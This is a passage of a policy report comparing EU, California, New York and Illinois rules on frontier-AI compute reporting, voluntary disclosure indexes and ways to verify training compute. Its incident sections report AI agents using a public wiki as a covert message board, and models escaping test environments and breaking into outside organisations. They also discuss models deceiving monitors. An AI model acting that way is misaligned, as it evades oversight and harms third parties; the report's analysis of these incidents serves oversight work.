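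After release, the developer has to report serious incidents. BCLP gives the deadlines as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission published a standard template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

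The fourth document is a public summary of the content used for training. Every developer of a general-purpose model must publish one, including those that release models free of charge. The European Commission's template sets a "common minimal baseline" for the summary, according to its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Slaughter and May's *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training* notes that the summary must appear on the developer's website and wherever the developer publicly distributes the model. Developers can say less about some data, such as data they have licensed.

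Copyright holders have the most at stake in reading the summary, since they want to know whether a developer used their work. Developers therefore also describe how they respected requests not to use material for training, and how they removed illegal content. The summary may still not show whether a particular book was used. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* reports that the Commission will not audit the content itself, though it can act on complaints and on alerts from its panel of scientific advisers. Publication partly makes up for this, because thousands of authors and publishers can compare a summary with what they know about their own websites, whereas outsiders cannot check the compute figure in a confidential form.

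### What has happened since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could not punish anyone under these rules. It held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers, which it still prefers to use first. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand documents, test models, order a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for turnovers above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission can also impose a fine for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to a request. A developer could therefore be fined for a careless form even if it broke no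 other rule. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), advises developers to make sure that their documents are complete, current and consistent with one another.

The first formal requests went out within a month. Mätzler, a partner in a firm that represents developers before the AI Office, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A legal commentary on Mondaq gives 29 August, which is too late, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests. The Commission does not seem to have published a date. The 24th is the best supported, although some requests may have gone out later.

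Reports also differ on which companies received which questions. Borak reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received questions about safety, security and training. According to Mondaq, more than 30 companies received questions only about copyright and training data, because they had not published a training summary and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, later said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten companies, those with the most advanced models, received the safety questions and about twenty received the copyright questions. Those numbers add up to roughly the spokesman's total, so Mondaq probably applied that total to the copyright group alone.

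The safety requests covered how developers protect their models, monitor them after release and have outsiders evaluate them. Mätzler adds that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties. In October, Virkkunen named OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms as recipients, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

*Article 91*, on the European Commission's AI Act site, obliges developers of general-purpose models to supply the information the AI Office requests, even though the office titled the requests "Simple request for information". Companies may ignore a simple request under a separate part of the Act, on AI systems, according to Mondaq. Each request under Article 91 must specify what the Commission wants, why and by when, and mention the fines for a bad answer.

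Missing training summaries unsurprisingly drew some of the first requests. Anyone can visit a company's website and see that there is no summary, so even a small office can check every company it knows of. Officials can't find a missing notification this way. They need to suspect that a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP and then estimate its compute from outside, or hear about it from an insider. On 3 August, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on other firms' models. These channels could be among the more useful parts of the system, since an engineer who worked on a run may know its size and whether anyone reported it.

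The Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and an incident at OpenAI was an early test of this requirement. Cornelißen reports that on 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents had used DseWiki, a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report, but its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before the company publicly confirmed it. Without the date of the report, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI complied, and the Commission has not said whether it thinks OpenAI did.

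Regnier said that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they plan. On 11 September, Regnier added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic directly, so officials had at least one source of evidence besides the companies' own documents.

Much less is known about the notifications. The Commission confirms that the AI Office has received information from developers since August 2025, but gives no number. About ten companies received safety questions, which roughly indicates how many developers the AI Office considers to be at the frontier. That number does not show how many developers notified the office, how many models each has above the threshold, or whether any notification arrived before training began.

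Article 52 would remedy part of this by requiring the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. No official list seems to have appeared by early December 2026, sixteen months after the duty to notify began. A list would be useful even if it didn't disclose compute. Researchers who had estimated from public information that a model took 3 × 10^25 operations could check whether it was listed and, if it wasn't, ask the AI Office why.

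## California, New York and Illinois: compute decides who reports, not what they report

California adopted the 10^26 threshold from the abandoned federal rule, but uses it only to determine which companies must report. Companies calculate their training compute to find out whether they meet the threshold, but their reports cover other things. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

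### Who has to report

SB 53 applies to *foundation models*, which learn from broad data and can do many different tasks. A foundation model is a *frontier model* if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*). The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, *reinforcement learning* (training a model on feedback about its own attempts) or other material modification.

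California's statute clearly counts the main run and later training together, which settles a question the federal proposal left open. But it does not mention synthetic data, failed runs or parent models, and it sets no estimation method or margin of error. Suppose a main run takes 8.4 × 10^25 operations, and generating private synthetic data for it takes another 2.4 × 10^25. Under the EU's counting rules, the total is 1.08 × 10^26. In California, the developer could argue that generating data is not part of the training run and that its model is therefore below the threshold.

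A company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model probably does not become a frontier developer, because the definition depends on how much computing power the company itself used.

The heavier duties fall on *large frontier developers*, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue roughly indicates whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A new company with $5 billion from investors and no revenue could train the world's largest model and still fall outside this category. The statute's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, also apply only to large developers, so the attorney general cannot seek them from a smaller developer that breaks the law by publishing nothing.

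### The four documents

| Document | Who writes it | Reader | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large developers | The public | Reviewed every year; material changes published within 30 days, with a justification |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | The public | By the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model |
| Summary of risk assessments for internal use | Large developers | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses |
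| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |

In the framework, a company describes how it manages *catastrophic risk*. The statute defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or escaping control. The framework must address ten subjects, including the levels of ability at which a model becomes dangerous, the use of outside assessors and the security of model weights. The company decides what to promise on each subject, and the law then obliges it to keep those promises.

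Every transparency report has seven fixed entries: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, its types of output, its intended uses, and any restrictions on those uses. A large developer must also summarise its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures.

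The incident report is the closest of the four to a standard form. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

### No document has to state the compute

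None of the four documents has to include the amount of compute used to train a model. A company can volunteer that figure, and it can also use its framework to explain how it divides its compute.

If a company releases a capable model without publishing a transparency report, a California official cannot tell whether training took less than 10^26 operations or the company is breaking the law. As with a missing notification in the EU, the official would have to estimate the compute from outside the company, which does not have to disclose the model's parameter count or number of training tokens.

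This hardly matters for the best-known companies, because they accept that the law covers them, but it matters more for newcomers and for individual models near the threshold. California has no register of frontier developers and receives no notice when a training run begins, so it has no list on which a company's absence would be noticed.

An employee could tell the state, but SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs the computing cluster and knows the size of every job may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

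California's law requires the Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions. The department has to consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered, and whether a company can tell before training starts whether it will be covered. One way to make coverage verifiable would be to require developers to state their compute, which would take almost no extra work, since they have to calculate it anyway. Developers might redact the figure if it had to be published, because they may remove trade secrets from published documents as long as they explain why and keep the full text for five years. Filing it confidentially with the Office of Emergency Services would avoid this.

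### Models in use before release

Before selling a model, a company can use it for months, for example to write software or help train the next model. No transparency report is due until the company releases the model to third parties. The EU's model report is also tied to a launch. California's quarterly summary is therefore unusual in covering models that no customer has seen.

The company must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It then sends the state a summary of "any assessment" of such risk. The statute does not set a length or a list of tests, or even require the company to name the models. A company that carried out no assessment in a given quarter could argue that it had nothing to summarise. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, and only officials with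 a specific need may read them. This protects secrets but also prevents outsiders from pointing out when a summary is thin.

Events in the summer of 2026 exposed a gap in the incident reports. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that an OpenAI model escaped a controlled test and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic said in July that its Claude models had escaped their testing environments and broken into three outside organisations.

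Such break-ins may not count as critical safety incidents in California. The statute counts theft of weights and loss of control only if somebody is hurt or killed, and harm from a "catastrophic risk" only if it comes from an event on the scale described above. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its own developer to subvert monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A model that openly breaks into another company's servers and injures nobody could fall outside all of these categories. OpenAI itself asked California to amend the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security.

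### One incident in three states

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state legislature first passed a version that combined the 10^26 threshold with a minimum of $100 million in computing costs, but the final text adopts California's coverage, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's.

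New York also requires large developers to register by filing a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the statement contains the company's identity and contact details and, if the company is privately or closely held, its ownership. Large developers also share the cost of running the scheme.

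The register will show which companies consider themselves large frontier developers. An official who believes another company belongs there can ask why it is missing. However, the details listed do not include compute, so the register alone cannot show whether that company belongs. The department's new AI office may write rules to implement the act, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes. It might be able to add a compute field without a new law.

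Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start a year later. From then on, large developers must pay an independent auditor to check their compliance every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent audit requirement, and gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

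An incident would produce paperwork in all three states. Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 a large developer discovers that one of its models has been deceiving its monitoring staff, seriously enough to qualify everywhere, but that nobody is in immediate danger:

| State | Who receives the report | Deadline | Required outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 16 March | None |
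| New York | Department of Financial Services | 9 a.m. on 4 March | None |
| Illinois | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general | 9 a.m. on 4 March | Yearly from 2028 |

The deadlines in the table come from the statute for California, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) for New York, and Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) for Illinois. A sensible company operating in all three states would write one report within 72 hours and send it to all three, so California's longer deadline is almost irrelevant to it. If an equivalent federal reporting rule is ever adopted, California can let companies follow that instead of its own.

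The deadlines are inexact because it can be unclear when they start. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that SB 53 does not define "discover". If an engineer suspects a model of deception on Monday and a committee confirms it three weeks later, either date could count as the discovery. The EU has the same problem in deciding when a developer knows that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP.

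The Illinois audit is the most important difference between the laws. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents it as a move from transparency to verification. An auditor with access to training logs could check whether a company had correctly left a model out of its reports. But auditors will examine only companies that already accept that the law covers them, and will largely compare each company's conduct with promises the company wrote itself.

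### The first year in California

SB 53's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Official figures are still scarce. In 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature its first anonymised report on incidents. That report need not count late frameworks or missing internal-use summaries, so it may reveal little about compliance with the other duties.

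The reporting system was late, and early in the year Mondaq's guide told companies that the office had not yet released it and was offering contact details in the meantime. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page now links to a portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries.

The most substantial study of the law's implementation is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. It describes a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. It calls the law a critical first step but treats basic matters as unsettled: which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also concludes that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure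 it receives enough information on serious incidents. Some contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the Office of Emergency Services, so the study benefits from close knowledge of the system but is not fully independent of it.

The law develops the "trust" half of that bargain much more than the "verify" half. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This is broadly right, because the Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports but has no routine power under the act to inspect a company's records. In September 2026, Newsom signed two further laws that, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, create a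 framework for independent audits and a register of auditors. These laws should make auditors easier to find, but they do not require a yearly audit, as Illinois does.

The evidence on the published frameworks is better. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks and compared successive versions commitment by commitment. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a threshold, who had to act or how binding the commitment was, then checked whether a reader of the developer's own account of the revision would learn about each change and its direction.

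In the eight revisions that came with an account, Zhu found 392 material changes. The account failed to mention 118 of them at all. For another 134, it named the commitment or the general type of commitment, but not the direction or substance of the change. The share that a reader could not properly identify was therefore

(118 + 134) ÷ 392 ≈ 64 per cent

Google DeepMind, for example, had set one threshold at AI that substantially accelerated research compared with 2020–2024 rates, such as by doubling them. The next version compared the acceleration only with "historical rates", while the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". Across all the revisions Zhu traced, three-quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Developers did not identify 70 per cent of the changes that weakened commitments, compared with 52 per cent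 of those that strengthened them.

SB 53 does not seem to have helped so far. The unidentified share was 60 per cent in three revisions before the law took effect and 67 per cent in five afterwards, but eight revisions are far too few to measure the law's effect. The coding also calls for some caution, because language models did much of it and no other person independently repeated it. When two different models coded a sample, the unidentified share came out at 52 and 55 per cent, compared with 58 per cent in Zhu's coding. The exact percentage therefore looks unreliable, but the finding that developers leave many changes unmentioned looks fairly safe.

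In June 2026, xAI made 44 material changes to its framework and published no account of them. Whether that broke SB 53 depends partly on whether xAI counts as a large frontier developer and partly on the meaning of "material modification", a term the statute does not define.

### Self-designed reports or a fixed form

Supporters of the flexible approach argue that AI changes too quickly for a legislature to choose the right questions. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that prescriptive rules can't keep up with. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* adds that disclosure leaves room for experiment and lets lawmakers respond to demonstrated risks. A form drafted in 2025 would probably have had no field for models breaking out of their tests, but a developer that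 foresaw the danger could have added it to its own framework.

But a company that writes its own commitments can make them easy to keep. Breaking one can bring a $1 million penalty, so a vague commitment is safer than a precise one. Zhu's results are consistent with this concern but do not prove it. Some of the weakened commitments may have been mistakes that a developer was right to abandon, and several of the revisions came before the penalties existed.

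SB 53's own findings support a fixed form. The legislature found that existing reports were not consistent or sufficient, and that the public needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law it passed has few standard fields. A common form would let officials compare companies, and an empty box would be easier to notice than a missing paragraph in a long document.

The best argument against a standard template is that matching entries can hide very different amounts of testing, so two separate explanations may be more informative. Outsiders can also score free-form documents against a common set of criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that detailed scoring shows each developer which criteria it failed and helps regulators find gaps. The most thorough assessment that Zhu found scored twelve developers against 65 criteria. However,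 outsiders can't score figures that a company hasn't disclosed.

Fixed forms and free text suit different kinds of information. Compute, the counting method, training dates and the time outside testers had are facts with settled units, so a fixed form could collect them without limiting how a company thinks about risk. Reasoning about whether a model is dangerous needs free text. Zhu proposes one more standard item, a list of every material change to a framework and the direction of each change. A *redline*, a copy with every edit marked, would be enough. Anthropic publishes redlines for most revisions but did not for its largest, which is a good argument for making them compulsory.

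California may go further. On 18 November 2026, its government released recommendations under which the state would take over from the companies in setting baseline safety standards. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the recommendations include wider incident reporting, power to order an emergency shutdown and independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. Officials could send testers in during training only if they knew that a run had started, and SB 53 does not require anyone to tell them.

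## What companies disclose when the form is voluntary

California does not ask for the size of a training run and the EU keeps the figure confidential, so outsiders depend on what companies choose to publish. Two voluntary schemes aim to get companies to disclose more. In one, companies answer a questionnaire largely in their own words. In the other, researchers score companies against a fixed list of questions, whether or not the companies cooperate.

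### The Hiroshima questionnaire

In 2023 the G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The G7 then asked the OECD to find ways to monitor who had adopted the code. The OECD tested a reporting form with 20 organisations in 10 countries, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, and launched it in February 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that promised to take part.

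The first 19 reports appeared in April 2025, and the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page lists a final total of 25 for the first round. Organisations that supply or use AI systems without developing them can also use a second version of the form. They can file at any time, and the next review will include reports received by 1 September 2026. The OECD publishes the reports but does not certify them.

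In *How are AI developers managing risks?*, Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025) analysed submissions from 20 organisations. They looked at how the organisations identify and manage risks, govern themselves, inform the public, label AI-generated content, fund safety research and contribute to global interests, but training compute was not among the topics.

According to Brookings, a think tank, the form is partly meant to let readers compare organisations. Prose answers make this difficult, because two organisations that both mention red-teaming may have done very different amounts of it. The filers also differ greatly, from multinational technology companies to small advisory and educational bodies. The reports are probably more useful for finding practices to copy than for judging which developer is more careful.

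The form may still help the organisations that fill it in. According to the *Reporting Framework* page of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, participants reported several internal benefits. Their reports fit Rose and Miller's argument that writing things down changes the writer, although organisations that volunteer to fill in a form are likely to think well of it.

### A scorecard with a hundred questions

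The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023, leaves less to the company's discretion. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, mostly about each company's flagship model. Of these indicators, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data and chips, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use after release. Each indicator comes with a sample answer and notes on what counts as enough information.

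The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven wrote their own reports. The researchers compiled reports on six others from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and one company said its team was too busy.

Two researchers independently scored each of the 1,300 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 89 per cent and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then saw their scores and could correct or add to their answers, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

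The final average on the Index was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14. Wan and colleagues disclose that the Stanford centre hosting the Index has a partnership with IBM, and say it did not affect the results. They also observe that almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of the sample answers. A template is meant to produce this consistency, even if it may look like coaching.

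A point means that a company disclosed enough, not that what it disclosed is true. The Index has no access to anyone's logs.

### The scores on compute

Nine of the indicators concern compute. They ask for:

- the compute used in the final training run, and the total including experiments
- how long the run took, on which chips and how many, and who provided them
- the energy, carbon emissions and water involved
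- how the company divides its compute among the teams working on the model

| Company | Compute indicators met, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer | 9 |
| DeepSeek | 4 |
| AI21 Labs, Meta | 2 |
| Alibaba, Amazon, Google, xAI | 1 |
| Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI | 0 |

The developers thought to use the most compute disclose the least about it. Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI each scored a single point, for naming the provider of their computing, which in each case is the company itself. Only IBM and Writer, neither of which is near the frontier, disclosed how much compute the final run took. IBM put the cost of its whole model at $10 million.

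Yes-or-no scoring can miss useful partial answers. Meta lost the point for hardware because it gave the type of chip but not the number. However, it did publish a total of 7.38 million H100 hours for its Llama 4 models. At 40 per cent utilisation, and with the peak speed that the European Commission uses for an H100, that comes to

7.38 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 ≈ 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP

The estimate would range from 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP at 20 per cent utilisation to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP at 60 per cent. Readers can therefore work out Meta's compute to within a factor of three, but the Index gives Meta the same mark on this indicator as a company that published nothing.

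### Disclosure rose, then fell

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The 2023 edition used only information that was already public. For the 2024 edition, companies wrote reports on request and published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Several stated their training compute for the first time.

The fall in 2025 is partly due to changes in the Index. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, many of the others became stricter, and low-scoring companies such as xAI joined the list. But of the nine companies scored in both years, seven lost points. Meta fell from 60 to 31. Mistral fell from 55 to 18, partly because its flagship was no longer a model with downloadable weights.

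Companies also became less willing to fill in the form. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025. This decline matters most for data and compute, because researchers cannot find figures that a company has never published. On 59 per cent of the indicators about what went into a model, only companies that wrote their own reports scored a point.

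Some companies clearly withdrew information. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that training had taken 6 × 10^23 FLOP, along with the energy used and carbon emitted, but in 2025 it disclosed none of these. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its compute provider. The 2024 edition showed that fixed questions and some public embarrassment can get companies to disclose figures they had kept private, but the only penalty for later withdrawing them is a lower score.

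### Why companies keep the figure to themselves

Google gives the most detailed explanation for not publishing its FLOP totals. It endorses the Frontier Model Forum's method of counting compute, but says competitors could combine a total with other details to work out how it builds its models.

This is a real possibility. AI21 Labs also disclosed in 2024 that it had trained on 1.2 trillion tokens. For a dense model, anyone can divide the compute by six times the number of tokens:

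6 × 10^23 ÷ (6 × 1.2 × 10^12) ≈ 8.3 × 10^10

Together, the FLOP total and token count suggest a model of about 83 billion parameters, so competitors could estimate its size even if the company wanted to keep it secret. But the FLOP total reveals much less without the token count, so this is a better argument against publishing both figures than against publishing either one.

Google also says that such details could help bad actors reverse-engineer its models and find security weaknesses. The security argument seems weaker for a compute total, which does not reveal how a company protects its servers. Google and Anthropic both disclose enough about their defences against model-weight theft to earn the Index's point for it, and this information would seem more useful to a thief than a compute total.

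Legal exposure explains secrecy about training data and risk tests better than secrecy about compute. Copyright holders have sued several developers over training data, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Publishing risk test results could also help people who later sue over harm. A compute total could reveal that a model is above a legal threshold, but Google does not give that as a reason for withholding it.

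Anthropic gave the same explanation for 27 indicators, stating that the information was proprietary. Commercial secrecy is probably the main reason companies don't disclose information about compute, since they now invest heavily in chips and see them as a competitive advantage. IBM and Writer do disclose it, but they have less to lose because they are not competing to train the largest models. They also sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of the risk of the models they use and so have more reason to ask questions.

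### Estimating what companies do not publish

In 2023, researchers at Epoch AI published *Please Report Your Compute*, an appeal to the field. Much of the group's work is still estimating figures that companies leave out. In a list from about mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 models that probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. It rated nine estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Eight of the speculative entries have no figure.

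The method depends on what the developer has revealed:

| What outsiders know | How they estimate compute | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and amount of data | Architecture-based formula | Nemotron-4 340B, 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Chips and training time | Hardware-based formula | GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Cost of training | Divide by the price of renting chips | Mistral Large, 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Test scores | Compare with models whose compute is known | GPT-4o, 3.8 × 10^25 |
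| The developer's resources and the quality of the model's output | Judgement | Veo 3, no figure |

Epoch AI estimates a model's undisclosed training compute from its test scores. For each test, it fits a curve of score against compute using models with known compute, then reads off the compute that matches the model's score. It takes the median of these results as its estimate. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, which is above the EU's threshold, but the model actually took 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it.

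An estimate like that would give the AI Office a good reason to question a developer, but it would not prove that the developer had failed to notify. Epoch AI also lists 22 models that it thinks are below 10^25 FLOP, though it cannot confidently rule out that they are above it.

Estimates of training compute based on test scores are likely to get worse if companies disclose less. Newer models get higher scores from the same compute, so the curves relating scores to compute must be fitted to recent models whose training compute is known, and there would be fewer of these. Epoch AI does not use test scores to estimate compute for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, because these models spend extra compute on each answer and their scores may relate differently to training compute.

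### A form for software to read

Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a standard *manifest*, a file of labelled fields that software can read and check, which would make voluntary disclosures easier to compare. A company would fill it in once and reuse it in several countries, and each government would apply its own limits to the figures. Wasi and colleagues expect the manifest to spread through purchasing rules before any treaty or law requires it, as lists of software components did after the US government began asking suppliers for them.

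In the standard's energy field, a company must report the energy used in the final training run of the model it releases. Reporting the energy used in experiments, such as trying out different settings, is optional, so that energy may go unreported.

How much this leaves out varies widely. IBM told the Index that it spent $2 million on its final pre-training run and $4 million on searching for settings, later training and related experiments. Writer reported about $6 million for compute and $1.5 million for research and development. If the imaginary developer of the 100-billion-parameter model used 4,100 megawatt-hours in its main run, its total energy use would be about 12,300 megawatt-hours in proportion to IBM's spending, or about 5,100 in proportion to Writer's. The mandatory field would read 4,100 in both cases. Spending is only a rough guide to energy use, and the two companies may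 have defined research differently.

The EU's reason for leaving failed experiments out of its compute count does not apply to a form field on environmental impact, because a failed experiment uses as much electricity as a successful one of the same size.

Making the field for experiments optional makes some practical sense, because some companies will not have kept records and one experiment may serve several models. But a blank field could mean that a company ran no experiments, did not measure them or preferred not to say. The Index handles missing data better, because a company that lacks an energy figure because it rents its chips can still earn the point by saying so and naming who has the information. The manifest could likewise require an entry for experiments and accept "not measured".

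The sample manifests also need work. One gives the impact of training in tonnes of carbon dioxide and the other in kilowatt-hours, so a program could not compare them without knowing how each company's electricity was generated. Neither has a field for FLOP or for the energy used in experiments. The manifest does improve on the EU's count in one respect. A developer that trained its model to imitate a larger one must link to the larger model's manifest, so readers can still see the energy used to train the larger model.

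Companies would sign their manifests digitally. Wasi and colleagues say a signature shows only that nobody has altered a figure since the company signed it, not that the figure was right. They propose that auditors check test results by repeating the tests on the same data. But an auditor cannot repeat a month-long training run to check its energy use, so they would need electricity bills or a cloud provider's records.

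## Checking a report against cloud and chip records

A compute form can understate the size of a training run or omit the run entirely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate problems because they call for different evidence. To check a declared figure, an official needs a second source of information about that run. To rule out undeclared runs, the official has to account for all the computing power that could have been used for one.

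### Comparing the developer's own figures

The easiest way to check a declared compute figure requires no outside source. The developer estimates its compute once from the chips and once from the model and its data, and the regulator compares the results. Erben and colleagues regard gaps of up to twofold as normal and would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. For any gap, officials could ask for the numbers behind each estimate.

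These margins are wide for a model near the threshold. If the architecture-based estimate is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, a hardware-based estimate of 1.6 × 10^25 would pass as normal, although it is well above the 10^25 threshold. The tenfold test mainly catches misplaced decimal points and crude falsification.

Energy use could provide a third estimate. The imaginary developer of the 100-billion-parameter model entered 4,100 megawatt-hours on its documentation form. At 700 watts per chip, that is about 5.9 million chip-hours, or 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. The developer calculated the energy from the chip-hours, so the match doesn't confirm either figure. An electricity bill would be better evidence, although it would also cover cooling and every other job in the building.

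Erben and colleagues concede that comparisons of this kind would not detect fraud. If a developer halved both its chip count and its token count, the two estimates would still agree. Erben and colleagues also suggest spot checks that infer compute from a model's test scores, but Epoch AI's estimates of that kind are too rough to prove a report false. Officials need records kept by someone other than the developer to confirm a figure.

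### What a cloud provider can see

Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers, which keep records in order to send bills and maintain their machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* sorts these records into five kinds:

| Record | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, payment details | Yes | Much of it |
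| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | In part, probably by slowing the job |
| Machine | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | In part, probably by slowing the job |
| Job | Code, data, training settings | No | Not applicable |

The provider can learn a good deal about a job without reading the customer's code or data. In 2024, a frontier training run typically used tens of thousands of chips on fast network links, working at a fairly constant rate and exchanging little data with the internet, whereas a service that answers users' questions has to exchange data with those users. Sorting jobs by such signs is called *workload classification*.

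Researchers have trained software to classify computing jobs automatically, and one classifier could distinguish jobs using ten different model designs with 95 per cent accuracy. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware, so jobs in real data centres would probably be harder to classify. Even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high, because a provider that classified 200 large jobs a year would mislabel about ten and might report some innocent customers to a regulator.

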